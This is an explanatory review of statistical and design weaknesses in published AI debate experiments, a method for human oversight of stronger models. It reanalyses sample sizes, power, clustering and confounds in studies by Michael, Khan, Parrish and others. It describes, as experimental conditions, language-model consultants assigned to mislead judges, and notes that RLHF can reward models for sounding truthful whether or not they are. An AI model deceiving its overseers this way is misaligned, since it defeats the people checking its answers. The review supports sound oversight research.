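# Statistical and design weaknesses in published AI debate experiments

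## What a debate experiment measures

An AI debate experiment tests whether a judge can find the right answer to a question by following an argument between two debaters who know more than the judge. The debaters, usually language models, defend opposing answers, and the judge, a person or another model, picks one. The researchers already know the correct answers, so they can measure judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right. A typical paper reports how many percentage points higher judge accuracy was with debate than without it.

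Researchers are interested in debate experiments because people may soon have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem the field calls scalable oversight. Developers train today's models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works while the raters can tell true answers from false ones. When they cannot, the training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out.

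Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable systems argue in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning the judge over. A debater who makes a false claim risks being exposed by the opponent, so the judge only has to recognise a flaw that has been pointed out, rather than find it alone. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) expresses the hope in game-theoretic terms, which is that in every equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing strategy) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Theorems show that a judge with little computing power can supervise quite complex tasks through debate, but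 they concern idealised debaters, and little follows from them about what happens when real models argue in ordinary prose before a human reader.

Most experiments test something narrower than the original debate proposal. They prompt existing models to debate but never use the verdicts to train them. They also have the judge read the whole transcript, whereas the original design required the judge to settle only one disputed part of the argument.

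### One trial from start to finish

An experimenter needs a judge who knows less than the debaters, and an answer key. Michael and colleagues, at New York University, got both by hiding a text from the judge. In their hidden-passage setting, the debaters can read a short story, while the judge sees only a question about it, two possible answers and whatever the debaters choose to quote. The best-known version is from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), who adopted the design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and used language models as the debaters.

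The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Crowdworkers read an entire document and then wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers. The organisers encouraged them to make the wrong answers tempting. Other crowdworkers then tried the questions, one group with unlimited reading time and another with 45 seconds to look at the document. The annotators also rated whether each question was answerable and unambiguous and how much of the text they needed to answer it, and they picked the most tempting wrong answer, called the best distractor.

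Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader, but fewer than half of the readers limited to 45 seconds, answered correctly. All untimed readers also had to agree that the question was clear, and their ratings had to show that it needed more than a trivial amount of context. The researchers kept two of the original four answers, the correct one and the best distractor. They used only science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so human judges are unlikely to have read them. The median story length is about 7,000 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models process text). Judging one question teaches a person something about the story, so each story could be used only once in the human experiments. This left 200 usable questions, and the main test used 47 of them.

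One of the published transcripts concerns a story about Eddie, who hopes to find uranium. The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer they prospect, find no trace of radioactivity and eat lunch, while in the distractor Eddie uses the hike to teach her all about isotopes.

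In the first round the two debaters write at the same time, without seeing each other's text. The debater with the correct answer quotes Eddie's hopes of finding uranium and his suggestion that they eat their sandwiches and go home. The opponent quotes a long passage where Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive in an atomic pile. To a reader without the story, this looks like strong support for the wrong answer. In the second round the first debater replies that the lesson happens later, over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The opponent offers more of Eddie's physics and calls the hike an educational journey. In the third round they argue about the timing again, and the opponent now says it doesn't matter. Khan and colleagues present this as a successful debate, and remark that a lone advocate could have found convincing quotations for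 either answer.

Software checks whether each quotation appears word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels matching quotations "verified", and the judge is instructed to trust nothing else. The software doesn't check whether a quotation supports the debater's point, as Eddie's physics lesson illustrates.

Each argument is limited to 150 words, so a three-round debate between two debaters has at most 900. The model debaters also plan in a private space that the judge never sees. To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had each one draft 16 versions of every argument, and a separate model, standing in for the judge, chose the most convincing.

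A human judge then gives a verdict by dividing 100% confidence between the two answers in steps of five percentage points, with no even split allowed, and writes a short explanation. The answer with the higher confidence counts as the judge's choice. Judges don't find out whether they chose correctly, because feedback would let them learn during the test.

Michael and colleagues ran their trials differently. Their judges could question the debaters, decided when to stop, and lost a small amount of their score for every extra round. The judges also learned the correct answer after each debate, because the researchers wanted to see them at their best.

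### What debate is compared with

A judge accuracy of 84% means little alone, since tossing a coin between two answers gives 50%. Every paper therefore adds other conditions.

In the unaided baseline, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues call this the "naive" judge, and Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call it direct question-answering. If the questions are sound and the judge has never read the story, accuracy should be near 50%.

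At the other extreme, the judge can read the text. The score in this condition is roughly the best that any help could produce. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a model judge with the full story scored 92.5%. They did not test people this way, and instead cite the 89% that Pang and colleagues' annotators scored on the hard questions with access to the text.

Consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, keeps the expert but removes the opponent. A consultant argues for one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. The consultant gets twice a debater's word allowance, so the judge has about the same amount to read. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a lone expert whom the rater cannot check is actively trying to mislead. Assigning the wrong answer exactly half the time also gives the judge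 the same starting odds as in a debate. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it would give. Researchers disagree about which form of consultancy makes for a fair comparison with debate.

With the two end points in hand, one can express a result as the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (accuracy with debate − unaided accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with the text − unaided accuracy)

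In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model judges were 75.6% accurate with debate, 48% unaided and 92.5% with the full text. Debate therefore recovered 27.6 of the 44.5 percentage points between the unaided and full-text results, or about 62% of the gap. Consultancy, at 54% accuracy, recovered about 13%.

### The headline results

In the first tests on QuALITY, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave human judges arguments by human debaters, with a single turn in one study and two turns in another. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues got the first positive result a year later. Two studies from 2026 used other material instead of hidden stories. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments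 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, and asked each judge for an answer before and after the session.

| Study | Year | Judges | Questions and judgments | Debate | Consultancy | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 2022 | People | QuALITY; debates of one or two turns | No significant gain | – | – |
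| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 2023 | People, from a pool of 19 | QuALITY; 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 2023 | People, from the same pool | QuALITY; 87 debates, 76 consultancies | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 2024 | 21 people | 47 QuALITY questions, 953 judgments; unaided: 24 questions, 480 judgments | 88% | 78% | 60% |
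| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 2024 | Language model | The same 47 questions | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2024 | 4 language models | 9 tasks of 128 questions each | Above consultancy on all tasks | Below debate on all tasks | Below debate where the text is hidden; mixed elsewhere |
| Elasky and colleagues, one of five model pairs | 2026 | Language model | 976 programming problems | 0.833 (macro-F1) | 0.692 (macro-F1, open consultancy) | – |
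| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 2026 | 507 people across five conditions | 100 pairs of claims, one session per person | 57.6% | 48.8% | 41.3% before debate; 51.3% before consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 2026 | Language model | The same 100 pairs | 79.0% | 76.6% | 85.3% before debate; 84.4% before consultancy |

*A dash marks a condition without a single headline figure.*

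The row for Elasky and colleagues uses a different scale, macro-F1. In their design, one model proposes a solution, a second model agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. Plain accuracy can mislead here because the proposing model in the table solves about 74% of the programming problems when it works alone. If its proposals were right that often, a judge who approved everything would score 74% without catching a single mistake. Macro-F1 guards against this by averaging the F1 score for correct solutions with the F1 score for incorrect ones. Each F1 score combines the share of items in that class that the judge finds with the share of the judge's labels for that class that are right. The judge who approved everything would get a macro-F1 of about 0.42. Across the five pairs of models, debate changed macro-F1 by +14.0, +14.0, +15.7, +1.4 and −0.2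 points compared with open consultancy.

The rows are hard to compare because the questions, debaters and judges all differ. Even within a row, the size of the gain depends on which column is the baseline. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy and 28 points higher than with no help, but the second figure compares the main test with a separate run on a smaller set of questions. The human study by Carro and colleagues has a low starting point partly because they balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

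### Reading the numbers

Suppose a judge's true accuracy is 80% and researchers collect 100 independent judgments. The number of correct judgments will probably not be exactly 80. The *standard error* is the typical difference between the measured accuracy and the true accuracy. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* judgments, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many judgments.

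A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Eighty correct judgments out of 100 give an interval from 72% to 88%. If researchers repeated the study many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

Debate experiments compare protocols, and the difference between two scores is noisier than either score. Suppose debate scores 80% and consultancy 70%, with 100 judgments each. The standard errors are 4.0 and 4.6 points, which combine as √(4.0² + 4.6²) to about 6.1. The 95% interval for the 10-point gain then runs from −2 to 22 points, so the data are compatible with no gain and with a gain about twice as large as the one observed.

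The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two conditions were equally good. In the example it is about 0.10. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. Michael and colleagues report *p* = 0.04 for the gap between their 84% and 74%. A *p*-value of 0.04 is often misread as a 4% chance that debate is useless. *P*-values also become misleading when researchers run many tests and look for the small values, since 20 tests of effects that do not exist will on average yield one "significant" result. Carro and colleagues adjust their *p*-values for this.

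*Power* is the chance that a study of a given size detects an effect of a given size. If the true accuracies are 80% and 70%, a study with 100 judgments per condition will reach significance only about 38% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the usual target, it needs about 290 per condition. A null result from a study with low power is weak evidence that there is no effect. Elasky and colleagues handle this well. For the two model pairs in which debate brought no gain, they calculated that they had 80% power to detect a lift of 3.3 or 4.6 points, so they conclude that any benefit is probably smaller than about 3 to 5 points, not that it is zero.

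All these formulas assume independent judgments, which debate experiments rarely have. If 20 people judge the same question and it is easy, most of them will be right. Such *clustered judgments* carry less information than the same number of independent ones. A standard correction divides the number of judgments by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of judgments per question and *r* measures how alike judgments on the same question are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Suppose 200 judgments are spread over 10 questions, so that *m* is 20, and *r* is 0.1. The divisor is then 2.9, and the 200 judgments are worth about 69 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error grows from 2.8 to 4.8 percentage points. Adding judges for the same 10 questions reduces this error less and less, so the study needs more questions.

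The same arithmetic applies to judgments that share a judge or a story. Michael and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their tests treat the debates as independent although several share a story or a question, and they add robustness checks. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge a single session, so no two sessions shared a judge. Elasky and colleagues used a bootstrap, redrawing their set of problems at random 10,000 times while keeping the results for each problem together, and measured how much the difference between debate and consultancy varied. Using the same question in both conditions can even help a comparison, because its difficulty affects both scores and largely drops out of the difference. Khan and colleagues rotated their questions among the conditions from judge to judge, so that each question appeared in every condition.

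Everything so far concerns noise, the random variation that shrinks as a study grows. Bias pushes the result in one direction and does not shrink with more data. For example, model debaters assigned the wrong answer sometimes admit or hint that it is wrong, which makes the judge's task trivial. Suppose that judges are right in 70% of the debates in which both sides argue in earnest, and that one debate in ten contains a concession that gives the answer away. The measured accuracy is then 73%. A study with 100 judgments is too small to distinguish 73% from 70%. With 100,000 judgments, the confidence interval would be less than a point wide and would exclude 70%, the figure the researchers wanted to know.

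Only a change in the design can remove this kind of error. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured answers in certain positions, regardless of the arguments. They therefore ran every model judgment twice, swapping the two answers the second time.

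## Human judges and human debaters

The two QuALITY experiments that found no benefit from debate used people in every role. In the earlier one, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations. The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and three of them judged each question. They could also look at the story for 90 seconds.

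The researchers compared judges who had only the story, judges who also had quotations, and judges who had the story, quotations and arguments. With the story alone, accuracy was between 62.5% and 70.2%, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding quotations raised accuracy to between 72.3% and 74.0%, and adding arguments as well lowered it to between 67.7% and 71.7%.

Sample size can't explain this result. The released data cover 1,472 questions, or about 4,400 judgments per condition at three workers per question. If the judgments were independent, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be about 1 percentage point. Even if clustering doubled that, the experiment would probably have detected a gain of 5 or 6 points.

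The experiment's design is a more likely explanation for the result. The 90-second limit probably wasn't the problem, since pilot runs with 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy, and judges who had the arguments took a median of 57 seconds to answer. It may matter more that judges could search the story for themselves and treat the arguments as optional. Of 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Workers who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them. The two writers also never replied to each other, so neither exposed the other's false claims, which is how debate is supposed to help judges. Parrish and colleagues suggest that debate might need several turns, and they don't treat their result as strong evidence against it.

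The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added one reply to each argument. The researchers recruited 32 judges, tested them in a pilot and kept the 16 who did best. These judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. After reading the arguments and replies, they answered 72.2% of questions correctly, compared with 74.8% when they had only the story and quotations. When the researchers changed the bonuses to reward abstaining more, accuracy was 64.7% with the arguments and replies and 66.7% without them. Neither difference between conditions was significant.

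This second null result is much weaker evidence than the first. The researchers used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across conditions, and the reported degrees of freedom imply that it included only 13 judges. The test could easily have missed a modest benefit, although the measured differences lean slightly against debate.

### The first positive result

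Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, let the judge question the debaters, and let the debate run until the judge was satisfied. They suggest that these three changes explain why they found a benefit where the earlier studies had not. Carro and colleagues, summarizing the same history, emphasize the hidden text. But Michael and colleagues also used different people, and they compared debate with a consultant who might be lying rather than with quotations without arguments. Because all of these changed together, the experiments can't show which one mattered.

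Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw only the quotations, so their results don't show how much of the judges' accuracy came from the arguments and how much from the quoted text. The amount of text may not have been decisive, since judges in debates were more accurate than judges in consultancies even though they saw less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%).

The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument, and six were among the paper's seven authors. Judges could tell whether the conversation included one expert or two, so the authors knew both the hypothesis and the condition when they judged. Nothing in the paper suggests that this swayed them, and all judges competed on a leaderboard that rewarded accuracy.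 Using outside judges would still avoid this possible source of bias.

The researchers ran 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies between February and August 2023. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The debate figure was 8.5 points below the researchers' estimated upper limit of 92.5%. Most of the judges' errors in consultancy came when the consultant was assigned the wrong answer, and these consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Only about 48 sessions would have had such a consultant, so the 40% is uncertain by some 14 points either way.

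Other measures also favoured debate. Judges reported a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct one, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who declares 50–50 at the outset and stops scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so judges in consultancies scored worse on average than if they had declared 50–50 at the outset. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies (*p* < 0.0001). The evidence for this difference in length is much stronger than the evidence that debate was more accurate.

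### How much depends on one verdict

Michael and colleagues report the accuracies as rounded percentages, but readers can work out the likely counts. For consultancy, 71 is the only number of correct verdicts out of 96 that rounds to 74%. For debate, both 129 and 130 out of 154 round to 84%, but only 130 gives a *p*-value that rounds to 0.04. The paper's breakdown of judges' mistakes is consistent with these counts. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/24 for debates and 1/25 for consultancies, as expected from 24 and 25 wrong verdicts. The counts are still inferred from rounded figures, but anyone can check them against the data that Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) deposited in the university's archive.

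The test divides the difference between the two accuracies by its standard error, calculated on the assumption that judges are equally accurate in debate and consultancy. Judges got 201 of 250 verdicts right across both conditions, or 80.4%. The standard error is √(0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)), about 5.2 percentage points. The measured difference is 10.5 points, or 2.03 standard errors, which gives *p* = 0.043.

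Suppose one judge in one debate had chosen the other answer:

| Correct in debate | Correct in consultancy | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 of 154 | 71 of 96 | 11.1 points | 0.030 |
| 130 of 154 (inferred result) | 71 of 96 | 10.5 points | 0.043 |
| 129 of 154 | 71 of 96 | 9.8 points | 0.059 |

One more wrong verdict would make the result non-significant, and an appendix to the paper does list one more human debate, 155 instead of 154. If the extra verdict was correct, *p* is 0.040, and if it was wrong, *p* is 0.056. The result depends just as much on the choice of test. Some statistical software applies a continuity correction by default when it compares two proportions, and with that correction the inferred counts give a *p* of 0.063.

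The 10-point difference remains, since changing one verdict moves it by less than a point. The evidence for debate is almost the same at *p* = 0.043 as at *p* = 0.059, although only the first is "significant" at the conventional 0.05 threshold. The 95% confidence interval, which runs from roughly 0 to 21 points, is more informative than that label.

Clustering could widen that interval, and a variance increase of only 7% would push *p* above 0.05. Under the correction for clustered judgments, three verdicts per story with a correlation of 0.04 would be enough, unless the two conditions shared enough stories to cancel part of the increase.

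Another objection is that Michael and colleagues did not adjust the *p*-value for multiple comparisons. The study has four conditions, including the two with AI debaters, which allow six pairwise comparisons. Adjusting for all six would have made the significant result non-significant. Not adjusting seems defensible, since they designed the study mainly to compare human debate with human consultancy.

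### Why small studies overstate effects

How large would the study have needed to be? If the true accuracies are 84% and 74%, the number of judgments per condition for 80% power is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.10² ≈ 256

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 in the first bracket corresponds to 80% power and matches the accuracy in debate only by coincidence. The actual study, with 154 debates and 96 consultancies, had about 46% power to detect a 10-point gain from debate, so an experiment of this size would miss a real gain of 10 points more than half the time.

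Practical constraints limited the study's size. Debaters had to read whole stories, and nobody could judge two questions about the same story. The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

When a study is small, its estimates scatter widely around the true effect, and only the large estimates reach significance. The significant results are therefore a selection of overestimates, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) calls it a fallacy to think a significant result is especially impressive because the study was small.

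In a study the size of Michael and colleagues', a measured gain is significant only if it is at least about 10 points. The next table shows how that threshold affects the results, assuming independent verdicts and a true accuracy of 74% in consultancy.

| True gain from debate | Chance of a significant result | Average size of gap in significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15% | 14 points |
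| 10 points | 46% | 15 points |
| 15 points | 83% | 17 points |

If the true gain were 5 points, a statistically significant estimate would be nearly three times the true size. Significant estimates would be similar whether the true gain were 5 points or 15, so a single one is little help in distinguishing between them.

Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this relative overestimate always grows as power falls. They also showed that when power is below 50%, the 95% confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. At 46% power the shortfall is negligible, but if the true gain were 5 points, only about 82% of these intervals would contain it.

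Low statistical power is also a problem in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) examined a collection of randomised controlled trials and estimated their median power at 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an extreme case from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. When a study with 6% power reaches significance, it exaggerates the effect almost tenfold and gets its direction wrong about a quarter of the time.

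The same New York University group had already published two null results, so to its credit it evidently didn't hide its failures. The winner's curse can still apply, because selection can also happen after publication. Van Zwet and Cator point out that it is enough for readers to concentrate on the significant findings, and people who cite human debate experiments as encouraging usually mean this one.

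One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. Van Zwet and Cator's simplest version starts with a prior assumption that true effects are spread around zero with standard deviation τ. It then multiplies the measured effect by τ²/(τ² + SE²), where SE is the effect's standard error. For the 10.5-point gain, SE is about 5.3 points, so the corrected gain is about 8 points if τ is 10 points and about 5 if τ is 5. Nobody knows the right τ for debate experiments, and a prior centred on zero may be too pessimistic for someone who finds the theory behind debate convincing. Even so, the best guess is probably below 10 points.

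In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael presented the result as evidence that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models argue well enough. He noted that it came from only one domain, but its sample size is also a limitation.

### Debates in February, consultancies in June

Michael and colleagues' study also had problems that a larger sample would not have solved. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June and added the AI debaters in July. The participants changed in the meantime as their availability shifted between spring and summer, and some worked much faster than others. The researchers disclose all this and attribute it to limits on engineering time, staff and foresight.

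Condition is confounded with date. By June, the judges who had been there since February had months of practice, which should have helped them in consultancies, but they had practised on debates. Michael and colleagues write that when they began regular feedback sessions, participants were already experienced at judging human debates and were still learning to handle consultancy, which would favour debate. The consultants were also new to their role and may have lied less skilfully than they would have with more practice, which would favour consultancy. It's hard to say which of these effects was largest, or even whether together they made the 10-point difference too high or too low.

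Judges varied a lot in accuracy, so the mix of judges could also have affected the comparison. The best two got all 36 of their human debates right. By the inferred counts, everyone else got 94 of 118 right, or about 80%. The 80% figure is not a fairer estimate of what debate achieves, because leaving out the best performers lowers any average. But a few judges can change the overall accuracy, which could bias the comparison if they judged more of one condition than the other.

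In response, Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between conditions while allowing each judge to have a different level of skill. In simplified notation,

probability of a correct verdict = σ(*b* + *c*ₛ + *u*ⱼ + *v*ₛⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The term *b* sets the accuracy in human debate, and *c*ₛ is the effect of switching to condition *s*. The term *u*ⱼ is the general skill of judge *j*, and *v*ₛⱼ allows that judge to be better or worse in a particular condition. The last two are "random effects", meaning that the model treats the judges as a sample from a wider population.

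The estimate for *b* is 1.8, and the effect of switching to human consultancy is −0.7 (*p* = 0.0487). For a typical judge, that corresponds to about 86% accuracy in debate and 75% in consultancy. The gap remains after adjusting for who judged what, and its size hardly changes. This reasonably addresses the worry that stronger judges happened to do more of the debates.

The model has no term for the date, so it can't separate the effect of consultancy from a judge's growing experience. It also leaves out who the debaters and consultants were, although the same 19 people filled those roles and surely differed in skill. Comparing only the sessions from June onwards would deal with much of the timing problem but would discard many debates. A new experiment could randomly assign each question and judge to a condition from the first day.

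The model also leaves out stories and questions. Each story featured in an average of 2.9 human debates, and each question in about 1.5. Michael and colleagues checked separately whether this mattered. If some stories were much easier to judge than others, verdicts on the same story would vary less than verdicts overall. They found little sign of this in human debates, where the variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall. But with so few verdicts per story and per question, the check could easily miss a small correlation, and even a small one would be enough to push *p* above 0.05.

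There has been one informal re-analysis. Dan Valentine, a co-author of the study by Khan and colleagues, wrote in an online discussion that his team had GPT-4 judge the human transcripts from Michael and colleagues, and that it too was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. He gave no figures. The re-analysis changed the judges but kept the same debaters, stories and dates, and GPT-4 may have read the stories in training, as Michael and colleagues warn. It is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of the human judges, but it isn't a replication.

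### The AI debaters

When GPT-4 filled the role of debater or consultant, human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, and the researchers report no difference between the two. These samples are too small to show that the two methods work equally well with AI debaters. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from debate runs from about −15 to +10 percentage points, so debate could have lowered accuracy substantially or raised it about as much as it did with human debaters. If the true gain had been 10 points, this part of the study would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting it. Showing that the two conditions differ by less than 5 points, with the usual 80% power, would take more than 1,100 sessions of each.

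GPT-4 was plainly a weaker debater than the students. It kept repeating itself. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated it much worse at responding to its opponent. As a consultant, it was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one, although that gap could be due to chance because there were only about 38 sessions of each kind.

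From these comparisons, Michael and colleagues draw their most hopeful conclusion, that debate gets better as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. Moving from GPT-4 to human experts, accuracy rises by about 6 points in debate and falls by about 6 in consultancy. The theory predicts this pattern, but the numbers are too small to establish it. Neither change is significant on its own. The proper test is whether debate's advantage over consultancy was larger with human experts than with GPT-4. It was larger by about 12.6 points, with a standard error of 8.3, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.13.

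## Human judges and AI debaters

Michael and colleagues found no sign that debate helped human judges when GPT-4 was the debater. Khan and colleagues tested debate again a few months later with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. They selected its arguments for persuasiveness and collected nearly six times as many judgments. Their judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

The researchers hired 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that recruits annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. For a week the recruits practised on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and learned the right answer each time. In the second week they judged 24 hard questions about stories without feedback. The researchers then dropped the nine who ranked in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other recruits or wrote poor explanations. They didn't screen by accuracy because anyone who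 needed debate would have no answer key, but they later found that agreement ranked the recruits in much the same order as accuracy would have.

The 88% therefore comes from able, practised judges, and an unscreened group would probably do worse in every condition. But the advantage of debate might not shrink. Judges differed most in how well they resisted a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, and much less in debates, so weaker judges may gain more from debate than the 21 who stayed.

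Those 21 judges worked through the same 47 questions under four protocols. In static debate and static consultancy, the judge read a finished transcript. GPT-4-Turbo had put the questions to the consultant in the static consultancy transcripts, while the human judge asked the questions in the two interactive versions. The researchers rotated the questions among the protocols, and no judge saw a question twice. The software generated a new transcript for every judgment, so two judges with the same question and protocol read different arguments.

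The researchers collected 953 of a possible 987 judgments, or about 238 per protocol and five per question within each protocol. Debate beat consultancy in both the static (*p* = 0.001) and interactive (*p* = 0.048) versions. Accuracy was identical in static and interactive debate, so Khan and colleagues conclude that letting judges ask questions doesn't help. But with samples of this size, the 95% interval for that difference extends about 6 points either way, so questions could still have a modest benefit.

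### What 953 judgments are worth

The 953 judgments are not 953 independent observations, because they share 47 questions and 21 judges.

The correction for clustered judgments uses a divisor called the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of judgments per question and protocol and *r* is the correlation between judgments on the same question. With five judgments, the design effect is 1 + 4*r*. Khan and colleagues don't report *r*. Carro and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.04 between language-model judges' verdicts on the same topic, and verdicts on the same question are presumably more strongly correlated.

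Khan and colleagues also pooled several people's verdicts on each question, which raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%. If five judges are each right 88% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 98.6% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation (*r*) of 0.1, that falls to about 96%. The pooled results therefore suggest a correlation somewhere around 0.1, though this estimate is rough, partly because the best pooling method gave more weight to confident judges.

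The next table shows what different correlations would do to the two *p*-values, if the researchers calculated them as though all judgments were independent.

| Correlation *r* | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments per protocol | *p*, static | *p*, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 238 | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| 0.04 | 1.16 | 205 | 0.002 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 170 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
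| 0.2 | 1.80 | 132 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 2.20 | 108 | 0.026 | 0.18 |

The static result remains significant until *r* reaches about 0.45, which is implausibly high. The interactive result stops being significant at about 0.005.

These figures are too pessimistic, because both protocols used the same 47 questions, so some of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Suppose that a share *c* of that variation is common to the two protocols. The design effect for the difference is then

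1 + (*m* − 1)*r* − *m* × *r* × *c*

With *m* = 5 and *r* = 0.2, this is 1.8 if question difficulty is unrelated across the two protocols (*c* = 0), 1.3 if *c* is 0.5, and 0.8 if the same questions are hard in both to the same degree (*c* = 1). Whatever the value of *r*, a test that ignores clustering overstates the uncertainty when *c* is above 0.8 and understates it when *c* is below 0.8.

Khan and colleagues reviewed all 161 wrong verdicts, and their findings suggest that *c* is below 0.8. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Debates are hard when a story has few good quotations for the correct answer, and consultancies are hard when it has many misleading ones, so the same stories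 need not be hard in both formats. If *r* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.5, the design effect is 1.15, which gives *p* = 0.002 for the static comparison and 0.065 for the interactive one.

The same reasoning applies to the judges. Each made about the same number of judgments under every protocol, which largely cancels out differences in general skill but not differences in how easily a consultant fools them.

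The researchers don't name the test behind the two *p*-values or mention clustering, and working backwards from the *p*-values doesn't settle whether the test allowed for it. If debate accuracy was 88%, an ordinary test of two proportions produces these *p*-values for gaps of 11.5 and 6.5 percentage points, an average of 9. A test with a design effect of 1.4 would need gaps of about 14 and 8 points, an average of 11. The actual gap over both versions was about 10 points, between the two averages. A mixed-effects model with a term for each judge and each question would address the objection, as would a bootstrap that redraws whole questions.

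### The baseline and the rounds before the test

This study's most quoted comparison is between the 88% and an unaided baseline of 60%. Khan and colleagues measured that baseline in a separate experiment on 24 other questions, which began three weeks after the main test. It produced 480 judgments, or 20 per question, and clustering matters much more with so many per question. The correlation is probably also higher than in debates, because unaided judges have only the wording to go on, and if one answer sounds more likely, most of them will pick it. At *r* = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 480 judgments are equivalent to 100 independent ones. The 95% interval for the baseline is then about 50% to 70%.

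The 24 questions may also have been easier or harder to guess than the 47 in the test. A language model without the story scored 48% on the test questions, which suggests that their wording reveals little about the answers and that people's baseline on them could be below 60%. Judges clearly did better with debate than by guessing, whichever plausible baseline is used. But the gain of 28 points could easily have been 20 or 35 if the researchers had run the baseline on the test questions.

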